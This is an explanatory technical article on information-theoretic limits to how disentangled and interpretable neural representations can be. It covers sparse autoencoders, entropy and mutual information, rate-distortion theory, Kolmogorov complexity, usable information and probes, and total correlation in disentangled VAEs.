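# Information-theoretic limits on how disentangled and interpretable a neural representation can be

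## Representations, concepts and the measures of information

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers stand for. Most of it tries to split the activity inside a layer into separate pieces that each stand for a concept, which is a property of the input that a person could name, such as "is a question" or "mentions Paris".

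The inner activity of real networks rarely divides neatly into concepts that a person understands. This may be only because the methods for dividing it are new, or there may be a limit, measurable in bits, on how cleanly it can be divided. Information theory, the mathematics of how compactly things can be recorded or transmitted, is the natural place to look for such a limit, and several groups have proved theorems of this kind. Their theorems bound different quantities under different assumptions, so the quantities need defining first.

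### What a representation is

A representation is the pattern of activity in one layer, written as a vector of numbers. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a picture of a digit becomes the three numbers [−2.2, 1.3, 0.1]. The numbers are unlabeled. If the first number, or coordinate, is high for red digits and low for all others, it stands for one concept and is called monosemantic. If it is high for red digits and also for even ones, it is polysemantic, and someone who sees a high value cannot tell which of the two properties caused it. A concept may also lie along a direction that combines several coordinates. For example, redness might be the first number minus the second, which is −3.5 for this picture. A feature is any coordinate or direction proposed as one element of the representation's meaning.

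In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the extraction used only text. Others respond to deception, sycophancy or security holes in code, and adjusting them changes what the model writes. The hope is that a reliable list of such features would let an engineer check a model for deception by looking inside it. The researchers warn against using their list that way yet, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. They add that the list is incomplete and that they lack a rigorous test of whether the features capture the model's actual computation.

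A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns to reconstruct the activity of one layer of the network being studied. Its encoder takes the layer's vector x and computes one number for each feature in a large dictionary, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and most of these numbers are exactly zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's direction dᵢ by fᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector b, giving the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on total feature activity, which pushes the SAE towards using few features per input. The dictionary is far larger than the layer because many researchers believe that networks store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions (superposition). The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues had 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 were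 active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. About 65% of the features in that dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Many later designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep a fixed number of active features per input.

### One concept per feature, shortness and faithfulness

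An explanation built from such features should be faithful, meaning that the reconstruction is accurate, and short, meaning that a few features suffice. Each feature should also correspond to a single concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats these three demands as separate axes.

An explanation can easily meet some of these demands and fail others. A printout of every number in a layer is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. "The model classified this review as positive because the reviewer liked the film" is short and uses one clean concept, but it is unfaithful if the model actually used the star rating. A limit on one of the three demands therefore doesn't by itself limit the other two, and most of the interesting theorems concern how requiring two of them affects the third.

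Researchers use "disentangled" and "faithful" in several senses. They call a representation disentangled when each coordinate stands for one concept, but some also require the coordinates to be statistically independent, which is a much stronger condition. Mencattini and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the SAE rebuilds the layer's vector accurately. In a broader sense, which matters most to somebody relying on an explanation, an explanation is faithful if its reader can recover the model's actual behaviour from it, wholly or within a stated error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, set a stricter standard for "mechanistic faithfulness", which requires an explanation to identify computations that the original model uses. They describe a case in which researchers edited a direction inside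 a model and changed its answer as intended, but the edit worked through a route that had been dormant until then. The direction was useful for controlling the model even though it gave a wrong account of how the model normally reached its answer. None of the measures defined below would detect that mistake on its own, because they all rely on statistics or on descriptions of inputs and outputs.

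### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of a random quantity X as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values x that X can take and p(x) is the probability of each. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to record the value of X. More exactly, the best code for single values has an average length somewhere between H(X) and H(X) + 1. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads with probability p has entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so a concept that holds for one sentence in ten has an entropy of h(0.1) = 0.47 bits. It costs less to record than a fair coin because one can usually guess it.

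The same arithmetic applies to dictionaries of features. Naming one of 33,554,432 (2²⁵) equally likely features takes 25 bits. Naming a set of 300 takes about 5,460 bits rather than 300 × 25 = 7,500, because their order doesn't have to be stated. In practice the average is lower, because some features fire much more often than others and some tend to fire together. The joint entropy of two variables is at most the sum of their separate entropies, H(X, Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y), with equality only when they are independent. The total correlation of several variables is the amount by which their joint entropy falls short of the sum of their separate entropies.

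Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity tells about another on average,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who has seen Y. Suppose half of all inputs are questions, and a unit in the network switches on for 90% of the questions and for 10% of everything else. Before looking at the unit, an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the input is a question. Afterwards the observer can guess correctly nine times in ten, which leaves h(0.1) = 0.47 bits. The unit therefore carries 0.53 bits about the concept. A detector with 90% accuracy sounds nearly perfect, and it delivers only a little over half of the information.

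Values like these are harder to obtain in real networks. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* that a network almost never maps two different inputs to exactly the same activity. The mutual information between a layer and the input or label is then infinite if the quantities are continuous, and otherwise equals the entropy of the inputs or labels, regardless of the layer. Some influential early studies overlooked this, so their estimates did not measure what was intended. To get finite and meaningful values, Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose activations take only a few distinct levels. Others have added noise to each activation. Any limit in bits on a representation depends on the precision set by a choice like these.

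Further processing cannot raise mutual information. If Z depends on X only through Y, because somebody computed it from Y, with or without added randomness, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, note that extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(X|Z) ≥ H(X|Y, Z). Once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X, so H(X|Y, Z) = H(X|Y). Subtracting both ends from H(X) gives I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Suppose a second unit copies the question detector but flips its value one time in ten. The copy agrees with the truth with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it carries 1 − h(0.18) = 0.32 bits, down from 0.53. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the intuition for deterministic processing, where renaming values one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged and merging values never increases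 it.

This means that no layer of a network holds more information about the correct answer than the input does. Likewise, an SAE's list of active features holds no more information about the input than the layer the SAE computed it from. If that layer has discarded the colour of a digit, no explanation computed from the layer alone can recover it.

### Descriptions with errors allowed

Rate-distortion theory addresses questions such as how much shorter an explanation can get if we accept some errors. The rate is the length of a description, in bits per symbol, and the distortion is the average error after decoding. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information I(X; Y) over all ways of producing a reconstruction Y from the source X whose average error is at most D. Shannon showed that no code achieves distortion D at a rate below R(D), and that codes for long enough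 sequences can get arbitrarily close to it.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, works the theory through for coin tosses. Take a fair coin X and a reconstruction Y that may be wrong a fraction D of the time, with D no greater than one half. The reconstruction carries I(X; Y) = 1 − H(X|Y) bits. Somebody who has Y can recover X by learning just one more thing, namely whether Y is wrong, and that yes-or-no fact has entropy at most h(D). So H(X|Y) is at most h(D), and the rate is at least 1 − h(D). A reconstruction that differs from the coin at random with probability D reaches this minimum exactly, which gives

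R(D) = 1 − h(D).

At D = 0.1 the rate is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per toss, the same as for the question detector, because both are fair coins seen through a 10% error. A thousand tosses fit into about 531 bits if the reader tolerates about a hundred mistakes. At D = 0.25 the rate drops to 0.19 bits, or about 189 bits per thousand tosses. At D = 0.5 it is zero, since guessing achieves the same error rate. The first errors allowed save the most bits. Accepting a 10% error rate shortens the description by nearly half, and the next 15 percentage points save about another third of the original length.

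These rates hold only for long sequences. Krishnamachari compares them with a one-bit code for two tosses, which records only the first toss and has the decoder output that result twice. This code uses 0.5 bits per toss and gets a quarter of the tosses wrong, while the theoretical rate for that error is 0.19 bits per toss. No one-bit code makes fewer errors, because the bit selects one of two reconstructions, which can match at most two of the four equally likely sequences. The other two sequences each produce at least one error. The explanation of a single decision is also a short message, so we should expect it to need more bits than the long-run formula gives.

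Mencattini and colleagues apply the framework to SAEs by imagining a sender who transmits only the active features to a receiver who already has the dictionary. Distortion becomes the mean squared error of the reconstruction. Rate, which Shannon measured in bits, becomes the average number of active features, each of which may be worth many bits. Shannon's theory also takes the minimum over every possible code, while this version takes it only over SAEs of a given design. A lower bound for SAEs therefore does not necessarily apply to every possible description of the layer.

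### The length of the shortest program

Entropy is a property of a source and gives no useful measure of a single object. A source that only ever sends one of two novels has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however intricate the novels are. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) measures a single string x by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. For a million zeros, the program needs a fixed instruction to print zeros and the number one million, which takes about 30 bits in the standard code that Grünwald and Vitányi use. The first million binary digits of π need the same 30 bits and a somewhat longer fixed program, even though they look patternless. A million tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly need close to a million bits, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

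The choice of programming language matters little for large objects. A compiler from one language to another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most a constant. A more serious difficulty is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Any program that outputs x gives an upper bound on K(x), but there is no general way to rule out a shorter one.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the same definition to whole models. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that returns the function's output for every input. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has a complexity of at most 16 million bits, plus the length of the code that runs it. Its complexity may be far smaller.

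### No agreed definition of "interpretable"

None of these quantities involves a person, and no agreed formal definition of "interpretable" connects them to one. Barbiero and colleagues say that the field has failed to settle on a definition, and they cite Murphy's 2023 claim that there is no universal mathematical definition and never will be. The position paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) disputes that there never will be one but accepts that the claim reflects the current state of the field. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines the task of building an interpretable model as minimising prediction error subject to the condition that the model is "interpretable" for a given user. The word is in quotation marks because it is still an open question which formal conditions would satisfy it.

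Barbiero and colleagues call a function interpretable to a user if translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating its input and letting the user reason from it. In their example, the inputs are pictures of zeros and ones. The function receives the code (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates as "even". The code itself translates as "not a one, not red", from which the user also concludes "even". By this standard, every function is interpretable in principle to some possible user. Checking the agreement on every input is infeasible even for pictures of 100 black-or-white pixels, because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures.

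Every theorem about the limits of interpretability therefore bounds a proxy for it. Mencattini and colleagues use how closely each SAE feature aligns with a single true concept direction, which presupposes that such directions exist and that somebody can identify them. Rao uses program length, counting a function as interpretable if its complexity is below some threshold k. This measure has the advantage of not depending on anyone's vocabulary, but it can overestimate or underestimate how easy people find something. A short program generates the digits of π, yet nobody can look at a stretch of those digits and see what comes next. The irregular verbs of English take many bits to describe, although native speakers have no trouble with them.

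## Why entropy alone cannot say whether a representation is readable

Program length can misjudge how hard something is to read, and mutual information does worse because it does not depend on how a code is labelled. Suppose g relabels the states of a representation Z without giving two states the same label. Since g(Z) depends on the input X only through Z, the data processing inequality gives I(X; g(Z)) ≤ I(X; Z). Inverting g recovers Z from g(Z), so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; g(Z)) as well, and the two quantities are equal. Entropy also stays the same, since g only moves the same probabilities to different labels.

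### Twenty concepts in a clear code and a scrambled one

Twenty independent yes-or-no concepts, each true of half of all inputs, have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. In a clear code, each of 20 on-off units stands for one concept. A scrambled code uses the same patterns of units but randomly shuffles which pattern stands for which combination. Both codes carry exactly 20 bits about the concepts, but a unit of the clear code carries 1 bit about its own concept, while a unit of the scrambled code carries, on average, less than a millionth of a bit about any one concept.

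To read the scrambled code, somebody needs a table showing which pattern stands for which combination. With N = 1,048,576 patterns there are N! possible tables, and Stirling's approximation gives the cost of naming one:

log₂ N! ≈ N (log₂ N − 1.443) = 1,048,576 × 18.557 ≈ 19.5 million bits,

or about 2.4 megabytes. A cleverer notation hardly helps, because a random table, like a run of coin tosses, almost never has a much shorter description. Somebody who cares about a single concept still needs about a million bits, to record for each pattern whether the concept holds. The key to the clear code is a list of 20 names.

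Entropy doesn't count the bits needed to describe the code, because Shannon's sender and receiver agree on the code beforehand. Each input takes 20 bits to send in either code, and the reader has to learn the 19.5 million bits once. Mencattini and colleagues make the same assumption when they count an SAE's active features but not the bits needed to describe its dictionary, which the receiver is assumed to have already.

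The length of the key does not fully measure difficulty, though. In a parity code, for example, unit i is on when an odd number of the first i concepts hold. The key is short: concept 1 holds exactly when unit 1 is on, and every later concept i holds exactly when units i and i − 1 differ. A person can decode it with pencil and paper. Yet every concept after the first is statistically independent of each single unit, so someone who inspects the units one at a time would conclude that 19 of the 20 concepts are missing.

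Trained networks can also produce representations that carry the same information but differ in how readable they are. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, encoded the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits with networks that were invertible by design, so no choice of weights could change the mutual information between the two encoded halves. A linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums, recognises about 85% of the digits from the raw pixels of the top half. It did better than that on some of the invertible encodings, and much worse on one that the researchers had trained to make it fail. They add that the classifier would probably do worse on a lossless image format such as PNG than on raw pixels, even though the format keeps all the information.

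### Continuous activations

Ehrlich and colleagues noted that the mutual information between a deterministic network's input and one of its layers is usually infinite or constant. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains why. A real number has unlimited decimal places, so a layer can record every detail of the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activity, even if the layer has fewer neurons than the one before.

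In an influential 2017 study, *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true mutual information between each layer and the input stayed at 12 bits. Their estimates changed during training because they first sorted each neuron's activation into 30 equal intervals. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the estimates approach 12 bits as the intervals shrink. The changes came from clustering, as the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together and fell into the same intervals.

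The width of the intervals can determine the result. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) gives an example in which the label has an entropy of 2 bits and each class forms its own cluster of activity. If the intervals are wider than the clusters but narrower than the gaps between them, the layer appears to carry all 2 bits about the label. If the intervals are wider than the gaps, the same layer appears to carry almost none.

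One way to make the mutual information finite is to add noise. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every hidden neuron. The mutual information then roughly equals the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable through the noise. For a neuron whose output lies between −1 and 1, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits the mutual information to ½ log₂(1 + 1/β²), which is 3.3 bits at β = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at β = 0.01. The effect of noise on the network's accuracy offers some guidance in choosing β. In digit recognition, the number of errors rose from 50 without noise to 51 at β = 0.1 and about 2,200 at β = 0.5.

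The other fix, which Ehrlich and colleagues chose, is to limit each neuron to a few distinct levels. A layer of d neurons with m levels each holds at most d log₂ m bits, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) shows that one can then calculate the mutual information exactly. Ordinary computer numbers are also discrete, but they are so finely spaced that almost every input gets its own state, which brings back the trivial answer.

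Neither repair makes mutual information a measure of readability. Relabelling the states of a quantized layer still leaves the mutual information unchanged. With noise, some relabellings do change it, because states moved closer together become harder to tell apart. But if the noise is equal on every neuron, any rotation of the layer's activity before the noise is added leaves the mutual information the same, and a rotation can turn 20 coordinates that each stand for one concept into 20 mixtures of all the concepts.

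### Information for a limited reader

The remedy is to specify what the reader can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule f takes a representation z and returns a probability f[z](y) for every value y of the concept Y. The uncertainty that remains for the reader is the average surprise under the best available rule,

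H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[z](y)],

or, strictly, the greatest lower bound if no single rule is best. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for a reader who has to predict without seeing Z. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z).

The set V must let the reader ignore Z, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

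A linear reader computes a weighted sum of the units and converts it into a probability. In the parity code, concept 2 holds when units 1 and 2 differ. Each unit is on equally often whether or not the concept holds, and no weighted sum does better than answering "50%" every time. The usable information is therefore zero, although the Shannon information is 1 bit. Suppose the code also has a unit, u₁₂, that is on exactly when units 1 and 2 are both on. The sum u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁₂ equals 1 when units 1 and 2 differ and 0 when they match, so a linear reader can give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to 1. This raises the usable information to 1 bit. Over all 20 concepts, 19 such units raise it from 1 bit to 20.

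This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which assumes the reader could have done the processing unaided. If V contains, for every rule f, the rule "first apply t, then f", then applying t beforehand doesn't help the reader. The extra unit helps the linear reader because no weighted sum can compute it. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which may contain all of an opponent's plans but are useless to an analyst until somebody decrypts them.

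Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simple enough V, the estimation error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the data halves the error. Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that their worst-case guarantee for Shannon information would require four billion samples in one of their experiments. They used four million after checking that more made no difference.

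Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the reader's computing time. They look for the program P that runs within a time limit T and minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(x)],

which is the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. They call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that a reader with this much time can learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which looks random to that reader. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly larger. To a reader who cannot search through the seeds, it looks like almost a million bits of noise with hardly any structure. (The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers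 generally believe.)

In the same framework, if a program turns data scrambled by relabelling back into clear data, and the reader has time to run it, the shortest description of the scrambled data is longer than that of the clear data by at most the program's length plus a constant. For the 20 concepts, the program consists mostly of the 19.5-million-bit table.

Programs of similar length can produce data that differ greatly in how much a reader with limited computing power can learn from them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates under a fixed rule. The models quickly learned one rule, made no progress on another, and kept improving on a third, which produced both randomness and learnable structure. Epiplexity measures the structure such a reader can learn, but that structure need not consist of concepts a person could name,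 so high epiplexity does not imply that people can read the data.

### Choosing the reader

Researchers were using limited readers before they had this theory. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on individual layers of image networks. The classifiers predicted the label better from deeper layers, even though those layers cannot contain more information about it than earlier ones. Such classifiers, called probes, in effect estimate the usable information for readers of their own kind. They are now among the most widely used tools in the field, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

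Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, because a weak one misses information that is there and a strong one can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of the second problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the maps between a network's activity and the steps of an algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a grammatical task, because the map supplied what the models lacked.

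Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose giving the probe the same design as the component that would have to use the information. They tested this on attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. They estimated that the grammatical tree of an English sentence contains 31.2 bits on average. A probe built like an attention head extracted up to 28.0 of these bits from the language model BERT, while a more constrained probe extracted only about 23. The result did not hold for an untrained network of the same design, so training had made the grammar readable. But when the researchers examined the attention heads that BERT had actually learned, none of them computed anything much like a grammatical tree. An attention head could extract the grammar, but whether BERT's heads do is still an open question.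 The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends adding causal tests, because high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information.

Recent studies often specify the reader they use. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image networks. In seven of them, the recoverable share of the variance fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, excluding layers that process one pixel position at a time. More powerful decoders recovered more in layers that actually compress their input, so the researchers treat the figures as lower bounds and do not present them as amounts of Shannon information. Comparisons between networks also depend on the reader. In *Bridging Functional and Representational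 Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show that two representations can appear different with a rigid reader and identical with a more flexible one.

### Reading from concepts to clusters

A standard probe tests one concept at a time and can miss combinations. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, reverse the direction. They sort the representations of many images into K clusters by distance, then train a linear model to predict an image's cluster from a long list of labels for its objects, scene, materials and textures. The score is an estimate of

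I(cluster; labels) = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels).

The model's average prediction loss is at least as large as the last term, so the score tends to understate the true value.

In an example from Laina and colleagues, red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles form four separate clusters, placed so that no straight line divides red from blue. A linear probe for colour is right only half the time. The reverse probe predicts the cluster perfectly from the colour and shape labels and, if the clusters are equally large, scores the full 2 bits. The network has a concept of "red square" without a separate concept of "red". When Laina and colleagues scored a range of image networks this way, the ranking was similar, but not identical, to the one from linear probes.

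The score also assumes a reader who groups images by distance and knows the concepts on the list. A concept that nobody labelled adds nothing to the score. The score rises with K, so comparisons between networks have to keep K fixed.

### Definitions that leave the reader out

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, define good explanations without specifying who will read them. An explanation, for them, is a function of a model's input and its output. They define four properties:

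- A layer is consistent with the explanations if inputs with similar explanations produce similar activity in it.
- A layer is explainable if inputs that produce similar activity in it have similar explanations.
- An explanation is valid if some function recovers the model's output from it, with at most a small error.
- An explanation is complete if nothing that is nearly independent of it predicts the output well.

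They prove that consistency carries over to later layers and explainability to earlier ones, provided that no layer magnifies small differences without limit. If any layer is explainable, so is the raw input, so explainability cannot be used to identify which layers are easier to read.

They also prove that valid explanations of yes-or-no outputs are complete. Suppose the model answers "yes" half the time, and its answer can be inferred from the explanation with 99% accuracy. Then at most h(0.01) = 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the answer remain. Anything independent of the explanation can carry at most that much information about the answer, so a guess based on it alone is wrong at least a third of the time.

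Validity only requires that a decoding function exists, however complicated. An explanation scrambled with the 19.5-million-bit table would still be valid and complete. Wolf and colleagues accept that they have not captured understanding, and say that this part of the problem cannot be formalised. Their two similarity conditions come closer to capturing understanding, because a random shuffle would usually separate neighbouring states.

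### Why an efficient code can look like noise

A message that makes full use of its channel has no regularities left, since the sender could have used any regularity to shorten it. In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004) extend this point of Shannon's to radio. They show that, for a fixed energy budget, the most informative transmission has the same spectrum as black-body radiation, and a receiver who doesn't know the code cannot distinguish the two. Some readers may therefore suspect that a very capable network must become unreadable simply by being efficient.

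A perfectly efficient code can still have a short key. The clear code for 20 concepts stores 20 bits in 20 units and uses every pattern equally often, so a stream of its patterns looks like coin tosses to anyone without the list of names. It is as efficient as the scrambled code and far easier to learn. Efficiency works against readability when concepts are rare or depend on one another. A concept that holds for one input in ten carries only 0.47 bits, so giving it its own on-off unit wastes more than half of that unit's capacity.

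The argument also assumes optimal encoding. Lachmann and colleagues call the argument a thought experiment and do not show how to reach the limit. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) objects that practical senders would avoid the frequencies that interstellar matter absorbs, leaving sharp gaps in the signal's spectrum that natural sources lack.

Ordinary neural network training rewards correct outputs and does not directly penalise unused capacity. More importantly, the next layer must be able to use each layer's output, and it can do only a limited amount of computation. As Alain and Bengio point out, a classifier's last step is linear, so training pushes the layer before it towards a form that a linear map can use. Evidence from trained networks fits this. A single attention-style probe recovers most of a sentence's grammar from BERT, and Sutter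 and colleagues found that simpler maps sufficed for a perfect match as training progressed. These results cover only concepts and algorithms that somebody thought to test, so other parts of the activity could be much harder to read.

The claim that a representation cannot be readable therefore has a definite meaning only when the reader is specified. A reader without limits can extract 20 bits from the parity code, while a linear reader can extract only 1. A useful theorem has to state which operations the reader may perform, how precisely they can measure the activity, and whether they are given the key. For linear readers, mathematicians can bound how many concepts fit into a layer. For human readers, the bound also depends on how much a person can take in.

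## Separate coordinates for concepts that depend on one another

Concepts in real data tend to be correlated. Most pictures of the sky show an outdoor scene, and tall people usually have long feet. Some definitions of a disentangled representation nevertheless require each coordinate to stand for one concept and the coordinates to be statistically independent. When the concepts depend on one another, a representation that meets both requirements loses information, however capable its reader is.

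Total correlation, which is zero only when the coordinates Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent, measures the dependence between them:

TC(Z) = H(Z₁) + … + H(Zₙ) − H(Z₁, …, Zₙ).

For two coordinates it equals their mutual information.

### Lossless, one concept each, independent

Suppose a representation has one coordinate per concept and each coordinate depends only on its own concept, so that Zᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ). Suppose also that every combination of the concepts' values can occur, and that the representation is lossless, meaning that it determines every concept. Then fᵢ must give each value of Cᵢ a different code, because otherwise two inputs that differed only in that concept could have the same representation. Each coordinate is therefore a relabelling of its concept. Relabelling leaves every entropy unchanged, so TC(Z) = TC(C), and if the concepts are dependent, the coordinates are too.

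The condition about combinations excludes cases where two concepts always agree. In those cases, one coordinate can record both concepts while the other stays constant, which satisfies all three demands. The condition is stricter than necessary. For example, "mentions Paris" never holds without "mentions a city", but the three remaining combinations are enough to force both coordinates to distinguish the values of their concepts.

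Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove a version that lets each coordinate depend on anything in the input. If two concepts share information but their coordinates share none, at least one concept cannot be fully recovered from its own coordinate. This follows from the data processing inequality. If concept A can be computed from coordinate Z₁ and concept B from coordinate Z₂, then I(A; B) ≤ I(Z₁; Z₂), so the coordinates share at least as many bits as the concepts do.

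As an example, let A be "shows an outdoor scene" and B be "shows the sky". In some collection of pictures each holds half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Recording A takes 1 bit, and recording B for somebody who knows A takes h(0.1) = 0.47 bits, so the pair has a joint entropy of 1.47 bits and a total correlation of 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. Three codes each give up a different demand:

- The plain code (A, B) keeps both meanings and loses nothing, but its coordinates share 0.53 bits.
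- The difference code (A, D), where D is "B differs from A", is lossless, and its coordinates are independent because D holds for 10% of pictures whether or not A does. But D doesn't mean B. On its own it carries no information about B at all.
- The blank code (A, constant) is independent and has no coordinate that mixes concepts, but it loses 0.47 bits.

Replacing the constant with a noisy copy of B doesn't help, because any coordinate that depends only on B and carries some information about B also carries some about A.

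The problem gets worse as the number of concepts grows. In a chain of 20 yes-or-no concepts, where each copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error, the joint entropy is 1 + 19 × 0.47 = 9.9 bits, so the plain code has a total correlation of 10.1 bits. An independent code can record the first concept and then, for each later one, only whether it differs from its predecessor. Reading concept 20 then takes all 20 coordinates, and without the first coordinate the other 19 carry no information about concept 20.

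People can still read the plain code. For dependent concepts, the theorem rules out only the definition of disentanglement that requires independent coordinates.

### The cost in accuracy

Funke and colleagues measured how much predictive accuracy a model loses when correlated quantities must have independent coordinates. In their simplest case, two quantities have a correlation of 0.8, and a linear model receives slightly noisy measurements of both and must predict each quantity from its own coordinate. The model explains 91.9% of the variance when the coordinates are unconstrained, but 69.8% when they must be independent. Most of this loss would occur even without noise. For noiseless measurements and correlation ρ, the best independent pair explains (1 + √(1 − ρ²))/2 of the variance, which is 80% at ρ = 0.8 and approaches 50% as the two quantities become identical.

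Leaving the coordinates unconstrained has a cost of its own. The model uses each measurement to correct the noise in the other, so when the researchers tested it on uncorrelated quantities, its score dropped from 91.9% to 87.6%. They propose a weaker condition that avoids both problems. The coordinates may share information, but only as much as the concepts force on them:

I(Z₁; Z₂ | A) = 0 and I(Z₁; Z₂ | B) = 0.

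The plain code meets this condition because A determines Z₁, but the difference code fails it because anyone who knows B can work out A from D. In the linear example, the model trained under this condition explained 90.9% of the variance with or without the correlation.

The pattern was similar on photographs of faces. Funke and colleagues chose training pictures in which most men smiled and most women did not, with a correlation of 0.8. An unconstrained network misclassified 4–5% of the common combinations, but 33% of smiling women and 49% of unsmiling men. Pushing the coordinates towards full independence raised the errors on common combinations to 24–28%. With the conditional version, the network misclassified 9% of the common combinations, and 19% and 25% of the rare ones. The method needs labels for the concepts during training, so it cannot discover concepts that nobody has named.

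### Training methods that penalised total correlation

Independence became popular because it seemed to offer a way to find concepts without labels. If the concepts behind a set of images vary independently, a network trained to produce independent coordinates might find those concepts.

Most of this work used variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder takes an image x, computes a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a code z, and samples z from a distribution q(z|x) with those means and variances. The decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the divergence KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), where the prior p(z) is a fixed distribution with independent coordinates. The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record samples from q(z|x) with a coding scheme designed for p(z). In 2017 Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which multiplies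 the divergence by a factor β greater than 1. On simple images, the β-VAE's coordinates often matched properties such as position and size.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, offered an explanation. Averaged over the images, the penalty splits into three parts:

I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

A large β therefore reduces total correlation, but it also reduces the information that the code holds about the image. The β-TCVAE puts the extra weight on total correlation alone, as does the FactorVAE, which other researchers developed at about the same time. Achille and Soatto (2016) had already found the connection between independent priors and total correlation in *Information Dropout*. If training can also choose the prior, as long as its coordinates stay independent, the best choice makes the last part of the penalty zero and leaves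 I(x; z) + TC(z). Assuming independence then has the same effect as penalising dependence.

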